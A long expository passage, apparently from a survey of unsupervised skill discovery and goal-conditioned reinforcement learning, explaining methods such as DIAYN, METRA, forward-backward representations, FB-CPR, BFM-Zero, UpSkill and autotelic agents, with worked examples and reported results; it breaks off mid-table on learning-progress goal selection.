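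The flaw also appears in robots. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with 100 codes and a DIAYN-style reward. When the discriminator received the robot's full state, including every joint angle, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but in most of the skills the robot just stood still in different poses. The skills covered only 22.2% of the measured range of speeds and body orientations. When the discriminator received only the robot's speed and rotation, the skills covered 42.9%.

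Novelty search avoids nearly identical behaviors by rewarding distance from earlier ones, but Lehman and Stanley had to choose how to measure that distance. DIAYN was attractive partly because it needs no such choice, but without a distance measure it can learn skills that differ only by slight twitches.

### Measuring distance in time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) brought back distance without requiring people to define it for each robot. It defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. A bent knee is a few steps away from a straight one, while the far side of the room may be hundreds of steps away. This temporal distance depends only on how the environment works, so it is the same whether the agent observes joint angles or camera images. Comparing images pixel by pixel would be a poor substitute, since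 a shadow can change many more pixels than a step forward does.

Mutual information measures how far the real pairing of states and codes, $p(s,z)$, differs from a world in which the two are unrelated, $p(s)p(z)$. It compares probabilities without regard to how far apart the states are. METRA replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the work of reshaping one into the other. Moving earth further takes more work, so distance now counts:

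$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(s,z),\ p(s)p(z)\big)$$

A standard theorem turns this into a search for a scoring function $f$. It should give high scores to states paired with their own codes and low scores to random pairs, but its values can't change faster than the distance between its inputs:

$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \max_{f}\ \big(\text{average score of real pairs} - \text{average score of random pairs}\big)$$

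Park and colleagues then simplified the problem until a network could solve it. They wrote the score as $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi$ is a learned representation that places each state at a point in a space with as many dimensions as the code. They looked only at the final state of each episode, and drew codes that average to zero, which makes the second term vanish. Finally, they split the journey from the first state to the last into single steps:

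$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|_2 \le 1$$

The constraint applies to every pair of states that are one step apart. The reward for a step is

$$r(s,z,s') = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

which is the change in the representation, projected on the direction of the code. Suppose the code is $(1, 0)$. A step that moves the representation by $(0.8, 0.6)$ earns 0.8, and the reverse step earns −0.8. A twitch that ends where it began therefore earns nothing overall.

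The same applies to a robot that strikes a pose and holds it. Each step can move the representation by at most 1, so if the robot can reach the pose in three steps, it earns at most 3 for the whole episode, however long it holds the pose. It can earn up to 200 by walking to a place 200 steps away. Under DIAYN, it could earn up to 3.91 at every step for holding the pose.

A representation with only two dimensions can't record every joint angle, so it has to capture whatever separates states most in time. For a walking robot, that is mostly its position on the floor. The agent therefore doesn't have to visit every combination of leg positions, while methods that reward only novelty got stuck trying to do that.

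Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. In two, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to learn from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that learned to travel in varied directions with both robots, and the first to do so from images without any task reward. An earlier method that maximised ordinary distances between states worked when given the robot's coordinates but not when given images.

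These results still depended on help from the experimenters, who coloured the floor so that the robots could tell from the images where they were, and who chose the size of the code for each environment.

The representation also lets a person direct the agent to a chosen state $g$. Subtracting $\phi(s)$ from $\phi(g)$ gives the direction to travel, and scaling that direction to length 1 gives the code. DIAYN's codes had no such link to goals that a person can specify.

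METRA's representation cannot capture that moving between two states takes longer in one direction than the other. A robot may drop off a ledge in one step but need 50 to climb back. The representation uses ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions, so it has to respect the smaller number and places the top and bottom of the ledge close together. Rewarding distance in time also favours large movements, although small ones matter most for a task such as threading a needle.

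### The dispute over why METRA works

Park and colleagues presented METRA as an alternative to mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, including DIAYN's lead author, argued that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success.

They began with the constraint. In theory it holds for every pair of neighbouring states, but METRA's program enforces it with a single penalty for all of them. It therefore holds only on average:

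$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|_2^2\big] \le 1$$

To check this, they trained METRA on the ant for 20 million steps. The average squared change was 0.988, almost exactly at the limit, but the values for individual steps varied widely. So in practice, METRA doesn't optimise the quantity its derivation describes.

With the looser constraint, the objective for learning $\phi$ is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and each transition from one state to the next:

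$$I(S,S';Z) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}\big]\Big]$$

The first term of this contrastive objective pulls each change in the representation towards the code that produced it, and the second pushes the change away from randomly drawn codes $z'$.

METRA uses something like both terms to train its representation, but only the first to reward the policy. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose there are just two codes, +1 and −1, and a step under code +1 changes a one-dimensional representation by $d$. With both terms, the reward is

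$$d - \log\frac{e^{d}+e^{-d}}{2}$$

For $d=1$ this is 0.57, and for $d=3$ it is 0.69, already almost at its ceiling of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. It is exactly DIAYN's reward, written in terms of $d$. Once the step has made the code obvious, moving further earns practically nothing. With only the first term, the reward is $d$ itself, and a step three times as large earns three times as much. (The representation can't simply inflate every step, because its own training objective limits its size.)

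Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration" for this reason. They built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains the representation directly on the contrastive bound and leaves that term out of the policy's reward. The rest of the name comes from how it estimates the value of actions. Instead of predicting a single future reward, a network predicts the total future change in each coordinate of $\phi$, with later changes counting for less:

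$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(\phi(s_{t+k+1})-\phi(s_{t+k})\big)\Big]$$

The value of an action under a code is then $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$.

Across six environments, with ten training runs each, CSF performed about as well as METRA, better on some tasks and worse on others. Using the contrastive objective in METRA also preserved its performance on the ant. But when Zheng and colleagues put the anti-exploration term back into CSF's reward, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. Changing how the score combines $\phi$ and $z$ hurt performance just as much.

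The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zheng and colleagues showed that an agent can learn a good representation by maximising mutual information, and that METRA's success doesn't depend on Wasserstein distances. But in their experiment, a policy rewarded for mutual information alone didn't explore, which confirms Park and colleagues' main complaint. Both methods work because their reward keeps growing as the agent moves further in the direction of its code.

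### Less practice, and real robots

METRA needs a lot of practice, partly because of how it reuses old experience. It stores each episode with the code the agent was following, and trains on the recording many times. But the meaning of each code changes as the representation changes, so a recording of a robot walking north may carry a code that now means "walk east".

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, correct the labels. Their method, GenDa, builds on METRA and replaces the old code with the direction in which the episode went according to the current representation:

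$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|_2}$$

Relabelling creates a new risk that the representation will make every episode point the same way, since all the labels would still fit. GenDa prevents this by penalizing directions that bunch together.

It also hides from the policy much of the information that the representation already captures, such as the robot's position on the map. A METRA policy that has always started from the same spot may otherwise learn to walk properly only near that spot. To test this, Park, Oh and colleagues trained a second policy to choose codes that would take the robot to a goal, from either its usual starting point or a random one. The figures are the percentages of successful episodes for robots that observed their own coordinates and joint angles:

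| Robot and starting point | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual | 52 | 35 | 83 |
| Humanoid, random | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| Four-legged robot, usual | 81 | 50 | 78 |
| Four-legged robot, random | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| Dog, usual | 1 | 1 | 55 |

The dog is a much more complicated body, with 38 controls. On the humanoid, GenDa reached 73% from the usual starting point after 2 million training steps, while the figure in the table was measured after 10 million. Each result averages only four training runs, but the gaps for random starts are too large for that to matter much. The gaps also suggest that the earlier methods' skills were more fragile than their coverage of the floor implied. Like METRA, GenDa favors large movements, and Park, Oh and colleagues name fine manipulation as GenDa's weak point.

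An agent also wastes practice when it learns the same skill several times. An ant that can walk north should be able to walk east by rotating the same movements 90 degrees, but METRA learns the two separately. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, build the symmetry into the networks, so that rotating the state and the code together rotates the action too. They prove that if the world is symmetric, at least one of the best solutions is too, so the restriction doesn't rule them all out. Their agents covered more ground than METRA's, and did so sooner, on both the ant and a four-legged robot that learned from images. But someone has to specify which symmetry to use, and for the robot that learned from images, they also repainted the floor so that its colours matched the symmetry.

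Most of this research stays in simulation, but Cui and colleagues transferred their learned skills to a physical Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. To keep the robot from learning only a set of poses, they split the discriminator into three. One receives only speed and rotation, another only the body's tilt, and the third only data about the joints. The reward averages their scores, so a skill can't get the maximum reward through its pose alone. Coverage was 58.7%, compared with 49.6% for the best single discriminator. This is a difference of 9.1 percentage points, which Cui and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 18.3%. Coverage counts only speed, rotation and tilt, so it doesn't measure variety in joint positions.

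The A1 also learned its skills with hand-written rewards. Besides the reward for distinctness, it received penalties for bouncing, rolling, collisions, jerky actions and high torque. These penalties don't specify which skills to learn, but they discourage many distinct behaviours that might break the robot.

### Distinct strategies for language models

Shah and colleagues tried to restore variety to a language model's answers with UpSkill, a method that adapts mutual information to text. It puts a short prefix such as "Strategy 3" before the model's answer, and the number serves as the skill code. If there are five strategies, a user who wants five attempts asks for one answer from each.

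For a problem $x$ and an answer $\tau$, the quantity to maximise is the average of

$$\log p(\tau \mid x,z) - \log p(\tau \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule this equals $\log p(z\mid \tau,x) - \log p(z)$, which is DIAYN's reward with the true probability in place of the discriminator's estimate. UpSkill needs no discriminator because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. For each word, UpSkill takes the log of its probability under the chosen strategy and subtracts the log of its average probability under all five, then sums these differences over the answer. It adds this reward to the usual one for a correct answer.

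In a small test, a model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. After ordinary training on correctness, the model succeeded in 79.3% of cases with either one attempt or five, because all five attempts were the same. With UpSkill, different strategies specialised in different arithmetic operations. Success within five attempts rose to 89.7%, but success on a single attempt fell to 39.0%.

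On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, there was no such sacrifice. The gains below are in the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, relative to the model before training:

| Model | Correctness only | Distinctness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | +3.8 | +5.2 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +2.8 | +0.8 | +3.6 |

The middle column shows that Qwen improved more when it was rewarded only for giving distinguishable answers, with no information about which were right, than when it was trained on correctness. The base model could presumably already use several methods and only needed training that rewarded using them all. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because Shah and colleagues tried several settings and left out runs in which training broke down. A smaller model that had already been trained heavily in reasoning lost 9.8 points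 with both rewards. The variety also didn't carry over to programming problems, where the Llama model did substantially worse than before training.

As with the twitch, a trivial difference can earn the reward here. Two answers that use the same method in different words are easy to tell apart, and the reward does not favour a new method over new wording. Shah and colleagues also tried a reward based on the meaning of the answers, the nearest equivalent to METRA's distance, but it brought no significant improvement.

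## Are skills learned without a reward good for tasks set later?

People who train a robot without a reward usually want it to do something useful afterwards. Researchers call a task set after this training a downstream task. The simplest approach is to try every skill code and use the one that scores highest on the new reward. This works only if the skills include a good policy for whatever task comes up.

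### How many rewards a set of skills covers

In the polytope described earlier, each corner is the best policy for some reward, so a complete set of skills would include one for every corner. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out how close an agent gets if it perfectly maximises the mutual information between its skill code and the states it visits, which is roughly what DIAYN tries to do. They started from the fact that mutual information is an average distance:

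$$I(S;Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)$$

Here $\rho(s\mid z)$ is the occupancy of one skill, $\rho(s)$ is the average occupancy of all the skills, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. The sum is largest when the skills are as far as possible from their average. This puts each skill at a corner, so each is the best possible policy for at least one reward.

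It also limits the number of skills. At the maximum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, because otherwise the agent could gain by using the further ones more often. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns: the common distance and the $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ independent numbers in the average occupancy, whose shares add up to 1. Each skill adds an equation, so $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills determine all the unknowns, and another skill could fit only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such coincidences with a regularity condition on the corners, and conclude that the agent learns at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct skills. Any extra codes duplicate skills it already has.

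In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 skills, while there can be up to $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ corners.

The vacuum cleaner example shows how an agent that maximises mutual information can miss a corner. The kitchen, hall and bedroom policies average out to a third of the time in each room, and each has a divergence of 0.46 from that average. Suppose there is a fourth corner, a policy that shuttles between the kitchen and the hall, with an occupancy of (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). It is the best policy for the reward (1, 1, 0), scoring 0.95 against 0.9 for the kitchen and hall policies. But its divergence from the average is only 0.24, so the agent never uses it.

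The cleaner loses only 0.05 here by lacking the fourth policy. The theorem counts missing corners, and an agent could miss nearly all of them and still have a reasonable policy for most tasks, though it might have none for the one task its owner cares about.

### Skills as a starting point

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved something more encouraging, about agents that keep learning once they know the task. Suppose an agent starts with occupancy $\rho$, an adversary chooses the reward $r$, and the agent adapts by moving to a new occupancy $\rho^*$. Its cost is

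$$\Big(\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]\Big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first part is the reward the agent still misses after adapting, and the second is a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The agent chooses $\rho^*$ to minimise the total. The starting point with the lowest worst-case total is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, which an agent can produce by mixing those skills at random.

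The cleaner's worst-case penalty is 0.46 if it starts from an equal mixture of its three skills. If it starts from the kitchen policy, the penalty is 1.46, because it must then change its policy much more when the reward is for being in the hall or the bedroom.

The theorem's weak point is its model of adaptation, in which the agent moves directly to the best occupancy for the new task. A real agent has to discover the reward by trial and error, and it can change where it spends its time only indirectly, by adjusting the weights of a network. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's version of adaptation amounts to a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. So the theorem is a reason to begin a new task by trying out the skills, but it gives no estimate of how much practice this would save a robot.

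### Preparing for a whole family of rewards

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train an agent to learn a continuous range of policies rather than a set of separate skills. The agent also learns a formula that turns any new reward into the code for a suitable policy.

The method relies on separating the world from the reward. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action is then

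$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

An agent can learn $M^\pi$ without any reward and fill in $r$ later. But $M^\pi$ is a huge table, and there is a different one for every policy. Touati and Ollivier compress all of them into two networks, a forward one, $F$, and a backward one, $B$, which each output a list of $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

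Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$, and the skill code $z$ is itself a list of $d$ numbers. Roughly, $F$ describes where an action leads and $B$ describes how to reach a state. Putting this into the formula for value gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

The last step defines $\pi_z$ as the policy that always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. With the code $z=z_r$, each action has the highest value given how the agent will behave afterwards, which makes the policy optimal. Given a new reward, the agent can therefore compute $z_r$ by averaging $B(s)\,r(s)$ over stored states and act without further training. To reach a particular state $g$, it uses $z=B(g)$.

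Training requires only a record of steps from one state to the next. The visits the networks predict from one state should equal a visit to the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits they predict from that next state, and training reduces any mismatch.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method in terms of features. Each state has a list of features $\phi(s)$, a rescaled version of $B(s)$, and the policy $\pi_z$ learns to maximise the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$. $F(s,a,z)$ adds up the features the agent expects to encounter, so the value of an action is $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. The formula for $z_r$ gives the code whose reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$ fits the new reward most closely across the training data.

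Suppose the vacuum cleaner's home has four rooms that appear equally often in its data, and that it has learned two features. The first is 1 in the kitchen and the second is 1 in the hall, and both are 0 in the bedroom and the study. With these features, $B$ is (4, 0) in the kitchen, (0, 4) in the hall and (0, 0) elsewhere. The owner now offers 1 point per step in the kitchen and 0.5 in the hall:

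$$z_r=\tfrac14(4,0)\times 1+\tfrac14(0,4)\times 0.5=(1,\ 0.5)$$

The cleaner is in the hall, next to the kitchen, and $\gamma=0.9$. The table compares its options under this code and under the code for the opposite preference:

| Skill code | Next action | $F$ (kitchen, hall) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | Enter the kitchen | (10, 0) | 10 |
| (1, 0.5) | Wait in the hall | (9, 1) | 9.5 |
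| (0.5, 1) | Enter the kitchen | (1, 9) | 9.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | Wait in the hall | (0, 10) | 10 |

The same networks send the cleaner into the kitchen for one owner and keep it in the hall for the other.

If the owner wants the cleaner in the bedroom, though, the formula gives $z_r=(0,0)$ and every action has a value of 0. No code can make the cleaner prefer the bedroom to the study, because their features are identical, so this task lies outside the family. The code $(-1,-1)$ would keep the cleaner out of the other two rooms, but the formula doesn't produce that code.

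Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, studied this last problem, where an agent has a better policy than the one the formula selects. They attribute it to the fit, which is dominated by states that are common in the data even when the task depends on rare ones. They adjust the code by estimating where each candidate policy would spend its time and how much reward it would earn there. Across 16 tasks with simulated bodies, this raised the average return from 592.5 to 627.2 without any new practice.

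$d$ limits how wide the family can be. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact version needs $d$ to be at least the number of state–action pairs. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, that is only 40 numbers, few compared with the million possible corners they cover. But a robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so its code is always too short. They also proved that the error in the predicted value can then be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

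They also point out that the training is circular. $F$ predicts the behaviour of a policy that is itself defined by $F$, so nothing guarantees that the two will converge. Their simpler version predicts only the behaviour of the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It gives up the promise of optimal behaviour but scored 24% higher on average across ten test domains.

### Objectives beyond rewards

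An owner might also want the cleaner to spend equal time in every room. As shown earlier, no reward on the rooms alone can make a mixture of policies strictly better than the best policy in it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to any objective that is a differentiable function of occupancy. The extension also covers the mopping task that no Markov reward can express. If the cleaner mops on a share $x$ of its visits to the kitchen and $y$ of its visits to the hall, the function $x(1-y)+y(1-x)$ is 1 when it always mops one room and never the other, and 0 when it always mops both or never mops either.

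The original policies always take the action with the highest value, so they can't randomise. Bagatella and colleagues add a training bonus for random actions, whose weight depends on the length of the code. A code of length 0 gives completely random actions, while one of length close to 1 gives almost no randomness. When someone sets an objective, the program samples 1,024 codes, estimates the occupancy of each, and keeps the best code.

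In a simple two-dimensional test, the new method and the original both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. When the objective was to spread out as widely as possible, the new method scored 0.90 and the original 0.37. On a task with a constraint, the new method scored 0.65 and the original 0, but the new method's results varied too much across three training runs for the size of this gap to mean much. It also reached a wider spread of states with three simulated robots. Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with perfect training, for any such objective there is a code that comes arbitrarily close to the best policy, but this again requires codes of unlimited size.

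### Bodies with many joints

All these methods need data that covers the states that matter, and Touati and Ollivier say their method doesn't solve exploration. This is a serious problem for humanoids because the number of possible postures grows exponentially with the number of joints, and few of those postures are part of any useful behavior.

Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 controls. METRA had earlier moved another humanoid across a coloured floor, but in its skills here the arms, legs, torso and head all moved independently. Rho and colleagues measured the statistical distance between recordings of people running and each method's closest skill, with 0 being a perfect match. The distance was 132 for DIAYN, 140 for METRA and 9.4 for their own method, which had learned from such recordings.

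METRA has particular difficulty with walking. If the agent observes only its own body, a complete stride returns it to its starting pose, so the stride earns no more reward than a twitch, which is none. Adding the agent's position in the room to its observations doesn't fix this, because METRA's representation then captures little besides position.

### Adding recordings of people

The forward-backward method has trouble with complex bodies too, and tends to collapse into a few policies when its data is poor. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with FB-CPR, which adds motion capture to the training. It used 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours, of people walking, dancing, doing housework and so on. They contain body positions but no rewards, labels or motor commands.

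FB-CPR turns each recording into a skill code by averaging $B(s)$ over its states. A discriminator then learns to distinguish state-code pairs in the recordings from those the agent produces. The policy maximises $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$ plus a reward for fooling the discriminator, so it learns to do well on many possible rewards while moving like a person. Imitation alone doesn't explain the results, because when Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the $F\cdot z$ term, the humanoid did worse both at earning rewards and at copying movements.

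They tested it on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recordings it hadn't seen, without any training on these tasks:

| Method | Average return on rewards | Poses reached | New recordings followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| ASE, an earlier method using the same recordings | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |
| FB-CPR | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR with a larger network | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |

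The smaller FB-CPR model earned 61% as much reward as policies trained specifically for each task. But 50 people who watched videos of the results judged that both approaches carried out the reward tasks about equally often. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of comparisons and the specialised policies more human-like in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what to do with the arms, and the recordings supply such details. The recordings also limit what the humanoid can do, and it struggled with movements on the ground, which are very different from most of them. It also had no way of sensing objects.

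In BFM-Zero, Li and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 motorised joints. They trained the model in simulation on 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and ran it on the robot without retraining. The robot followed dances and fighting moves, moved between target poses, and acted on rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching. Because the code for a sum of rewards is the sum of their codes, adding a reward for raised arms to one for walking backwards made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. It also kept its balance when kicked, and stood up after someone pulled it to the floor.

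Most of the evidence from the physical robot is qualitative. In simulation, the model Li and colleagues deployed had only 2.5% more error in following movements than an idealised version with full information and unchanging physics, but it earned 26% less reward. When they attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso, it lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better code without changing the network, and the robot stayed balanced for more than 15 seconds.

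Some tasks also fall outside BFM-Zero's family. *BeJEPA* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero describes everything relative to the robot's body, so its learned goals leave out the robot's position in the world and the direction it faces. An owner can ask it to walk forwards but not to go and stand by the door. Other researchers have widened the family by adding to the state. *I-BFM* (2026) adds objects and contacts, so that a humanoid can carry, push and kick things, and *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy perceive the terrain.

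Rho and colleagues needed far fewer recordings: 20, of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the agent began practising, they trained an encoder to map each recording to its own direction on a sphere. The agent then learned with DIAYN's reward. When the agent's code was a recording's direction, the reward was highest if its states resembled that recording, so it learned to imitate the movement. For codes elsewhere on the sphere, it had to find a new behaviour.

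Rho and colleagues' agent learned new variations on the movements in its training recordings. From one recording of a sidestep to the right, it learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. In a later test, the humanoid had to reach random targets while moving only sideways or only backwards, although no recording of those styles included a turn. It learned to do this reliably, even taking a long detour to reach a target in front of it while walking backwards. FB-CPR, trained on the same 20 recordings, switched to walking forwards when the target was in front. Rho and colleagues' agent didn't combine skills, however, and they leave combinations such as walking while punching to future work.

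### Choosing what should vary

Besides using recordings, researchers can steer an agent towards useful skills by limiting the information it uses to learn them. In Touati and Ollivier's experiment with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, $B$ received only the character's position on the screen, so the agent prepared only for rewards that depend on position. Cui and colleagues' four-legged robot covered more speeds and orientations when its discriminator received no information about the joints.

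In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to leap over gaps, climb onto platforms and crawl under barriers. It received a simple reward for moving forward and another, taken from METRA, for varied behaviour. For the second reward, they measured variety only in body height for climbing and crawling, and only in forward speed for leaping. The robot learned all three skills with both rewards, but learned nothing useful from the variety reward alone, even when they added its forward position to help. Choosing height for the low barrier already gave the robot much of the solution, because it has to lower its body to get under.

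The skills also became less varied as the robot improved. Early in training, 43% of randomly chosen skill codes got it across the gaps, and by the end 97% did, because the skills had converged on similar leaps. Almost any code then worked for this task, but the robot had less variety to draw on for the next one.

### What people supplied

None of these systems learned from a hand-written reward alone, but people shaped what each one learned:

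| System | What people supplied besides the simulator |
|---|---|
| Forward-backward agent in Ms. Pac-Man | The choice of screen position as the only thing rewards could depend on |
| FB-CPR | 29 hours of recordings, without any that involved objects, and realistic limits on joints and forces |
| BFM-Zero | 40 long recordings, penalties for unsafe movements, and random variations in weight, friction and other physical properties |
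| Reference Grounded Skill Discovery | 20 recordings, starting poses taken from them, and a rule that ended an episode when the humanoid fell |
| Four-legged robot on obstacles | A reward for moving forward and a choice of what to vary for each obstacle |

Unlike a predefined reward, this help doesn't fix the task in advance. FB-CPR produced sensible behaviour for many of the 45 rewards written after its training. But the recordings show people walking somewhere, dancing or cleaning a house, so they contain a good deal of information about which tasks are worth preparing for. The humanoids depended on that information much as language models depend on human text, and they did worst on tasks for which the recordings were least useful.

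## How does an agent choose and reward its own goals?

With skill codes, a robot first learns a behaviour, for example under code 7, and someone then finds a use for it. An autotelic agent first chooses a goal, then tries to achieve it and judges the attempt itself.

### The loop

Colas and colleagues describe such agents in their survey as variations on one loop. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's goals are places to push a chair to. One turn of the loop goes like this:

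1. The cleaner observes the room and draws a goal, such as having the chair against the north wall.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps, with the goal as an extra input to its policy, and stores what happens.
3. Its achievement function scores the attempt. The chair is nowhere near the north wall, so the score is 0.
4. It relabels the attempt. The chair ended up under the window, so the same recording is also a successful attempt to push the chair under the window.
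5. It trains its policy on both versions.
6. It updates anything else that it learns, such as its descriptions of goals, its achievement function, and how often it draws each goal.

The fourth step comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player has learned how to score in a net that stands further to the right. Relabelling works because the goal affects only which actions the agent picks. The puck would have slid to the same place whatever the player was aiming at. (The learning algorithm does have to be able to learn from actions chosen for another purpose, which not all can.)

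The simplest test of relabelling used a row of bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the agent loses a point at every step until the row matches a random target. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling, but with it solved rows of 50, which have about $10^{15}$ possible arrangements. A simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air, and its policies worked on the physical robot too. A reward that only indicated whether the object was at its target worked better than hand-designed rewards that also gave credit for getting closer.

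In these experiments, the agent drew its goals at random from a range the researchers had defined. Relabelling makes goals much easier to learn, but an agent still needs a source of goals and a way to choose among them.

### Positions, images and sentences

The simplest goals are target states, such as coordinates for an object. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used them to train a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. The arm had four families of goals: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it, and stacking one on the other. Each family had its own target coordinates and its own rule for success, and one policy network learned them all. The experiments also included impossible families, which involved cubes out of the arm's reach. The agent moved from easier goals to harder ones, and it handled impossible goals, forgetting and changes to its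 body better than an agent that chose goals at random. But people had written all the goal descriptions and reward functions, so the agent chose only which goals to practise.

A robot with only a camera has no coordinates to aim for. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had it aim for images instead. Their method, RIG, first lets the robot move at random and collects images. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them, then trains on these images. It also learns to arrange the lists so that a randomly drawn list usually corresponds to a plausible image. To set itself a goal, the robot draws a list, $z_g$. If $e(s)$ is the compressed version of what it sees, its reward is

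$$r = -\|e(s)-z_g\|$$

so it earns more as its view gets closer to the goal. A physical robot learned to manipulate objects this way, without anyone measuring where the objects were. But not every image the network can produce is a sensible goal. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every such image from any starting point, while some may show arrangements that are physically implausible.

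Sentences can describe goals that no single image captures, such as "grasp any blue thing". *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that learns such goals in a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. The agent can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water. After each episode, a program acting as a parent describes what the agent has done in sentences such as "grasp red cat", which the agent adds to its list of goals.

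IMAGINE also learns its own reward function from the descriptions. It trains a classifier on final states paired with sentences, counting a sentence as true if the parent said it about that state and false if the parent left it out. The agent can then use the classifier to judge later attempts without the parent. It reached about 95% of the goals the parent had described. Of the three systems, only IMAGINE learned what counts as success, and it did so from a parent that already knew which descriptions were true.

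### Choosing by learning progress

An agent with many goals can waste most of its time on ones it has already mastered or can't reach. CURIOUS avoids this by following learning progress, which also seems to guide people's choices. In 10% of its episodes, it tests itself without any random exploration. Its competence $C_i$ on a family of goals is its success rate over the last $l$ tests, and its progress is the change from the $l$ tests before that:

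$$LP_i = C_i(\text{now})-C_i(l\text{ tests ago})$$

With $N$ families, it then chooses family $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\epsilon}{N}+(1-\epsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of practice that it divides evenly. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has three goals and $\epsilon=0.2$:

| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
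| Wait by the door | 98% | 98% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Climb the stairs | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Push the chair to the wall | 30% | 45% | 0.15 | 86.7% |

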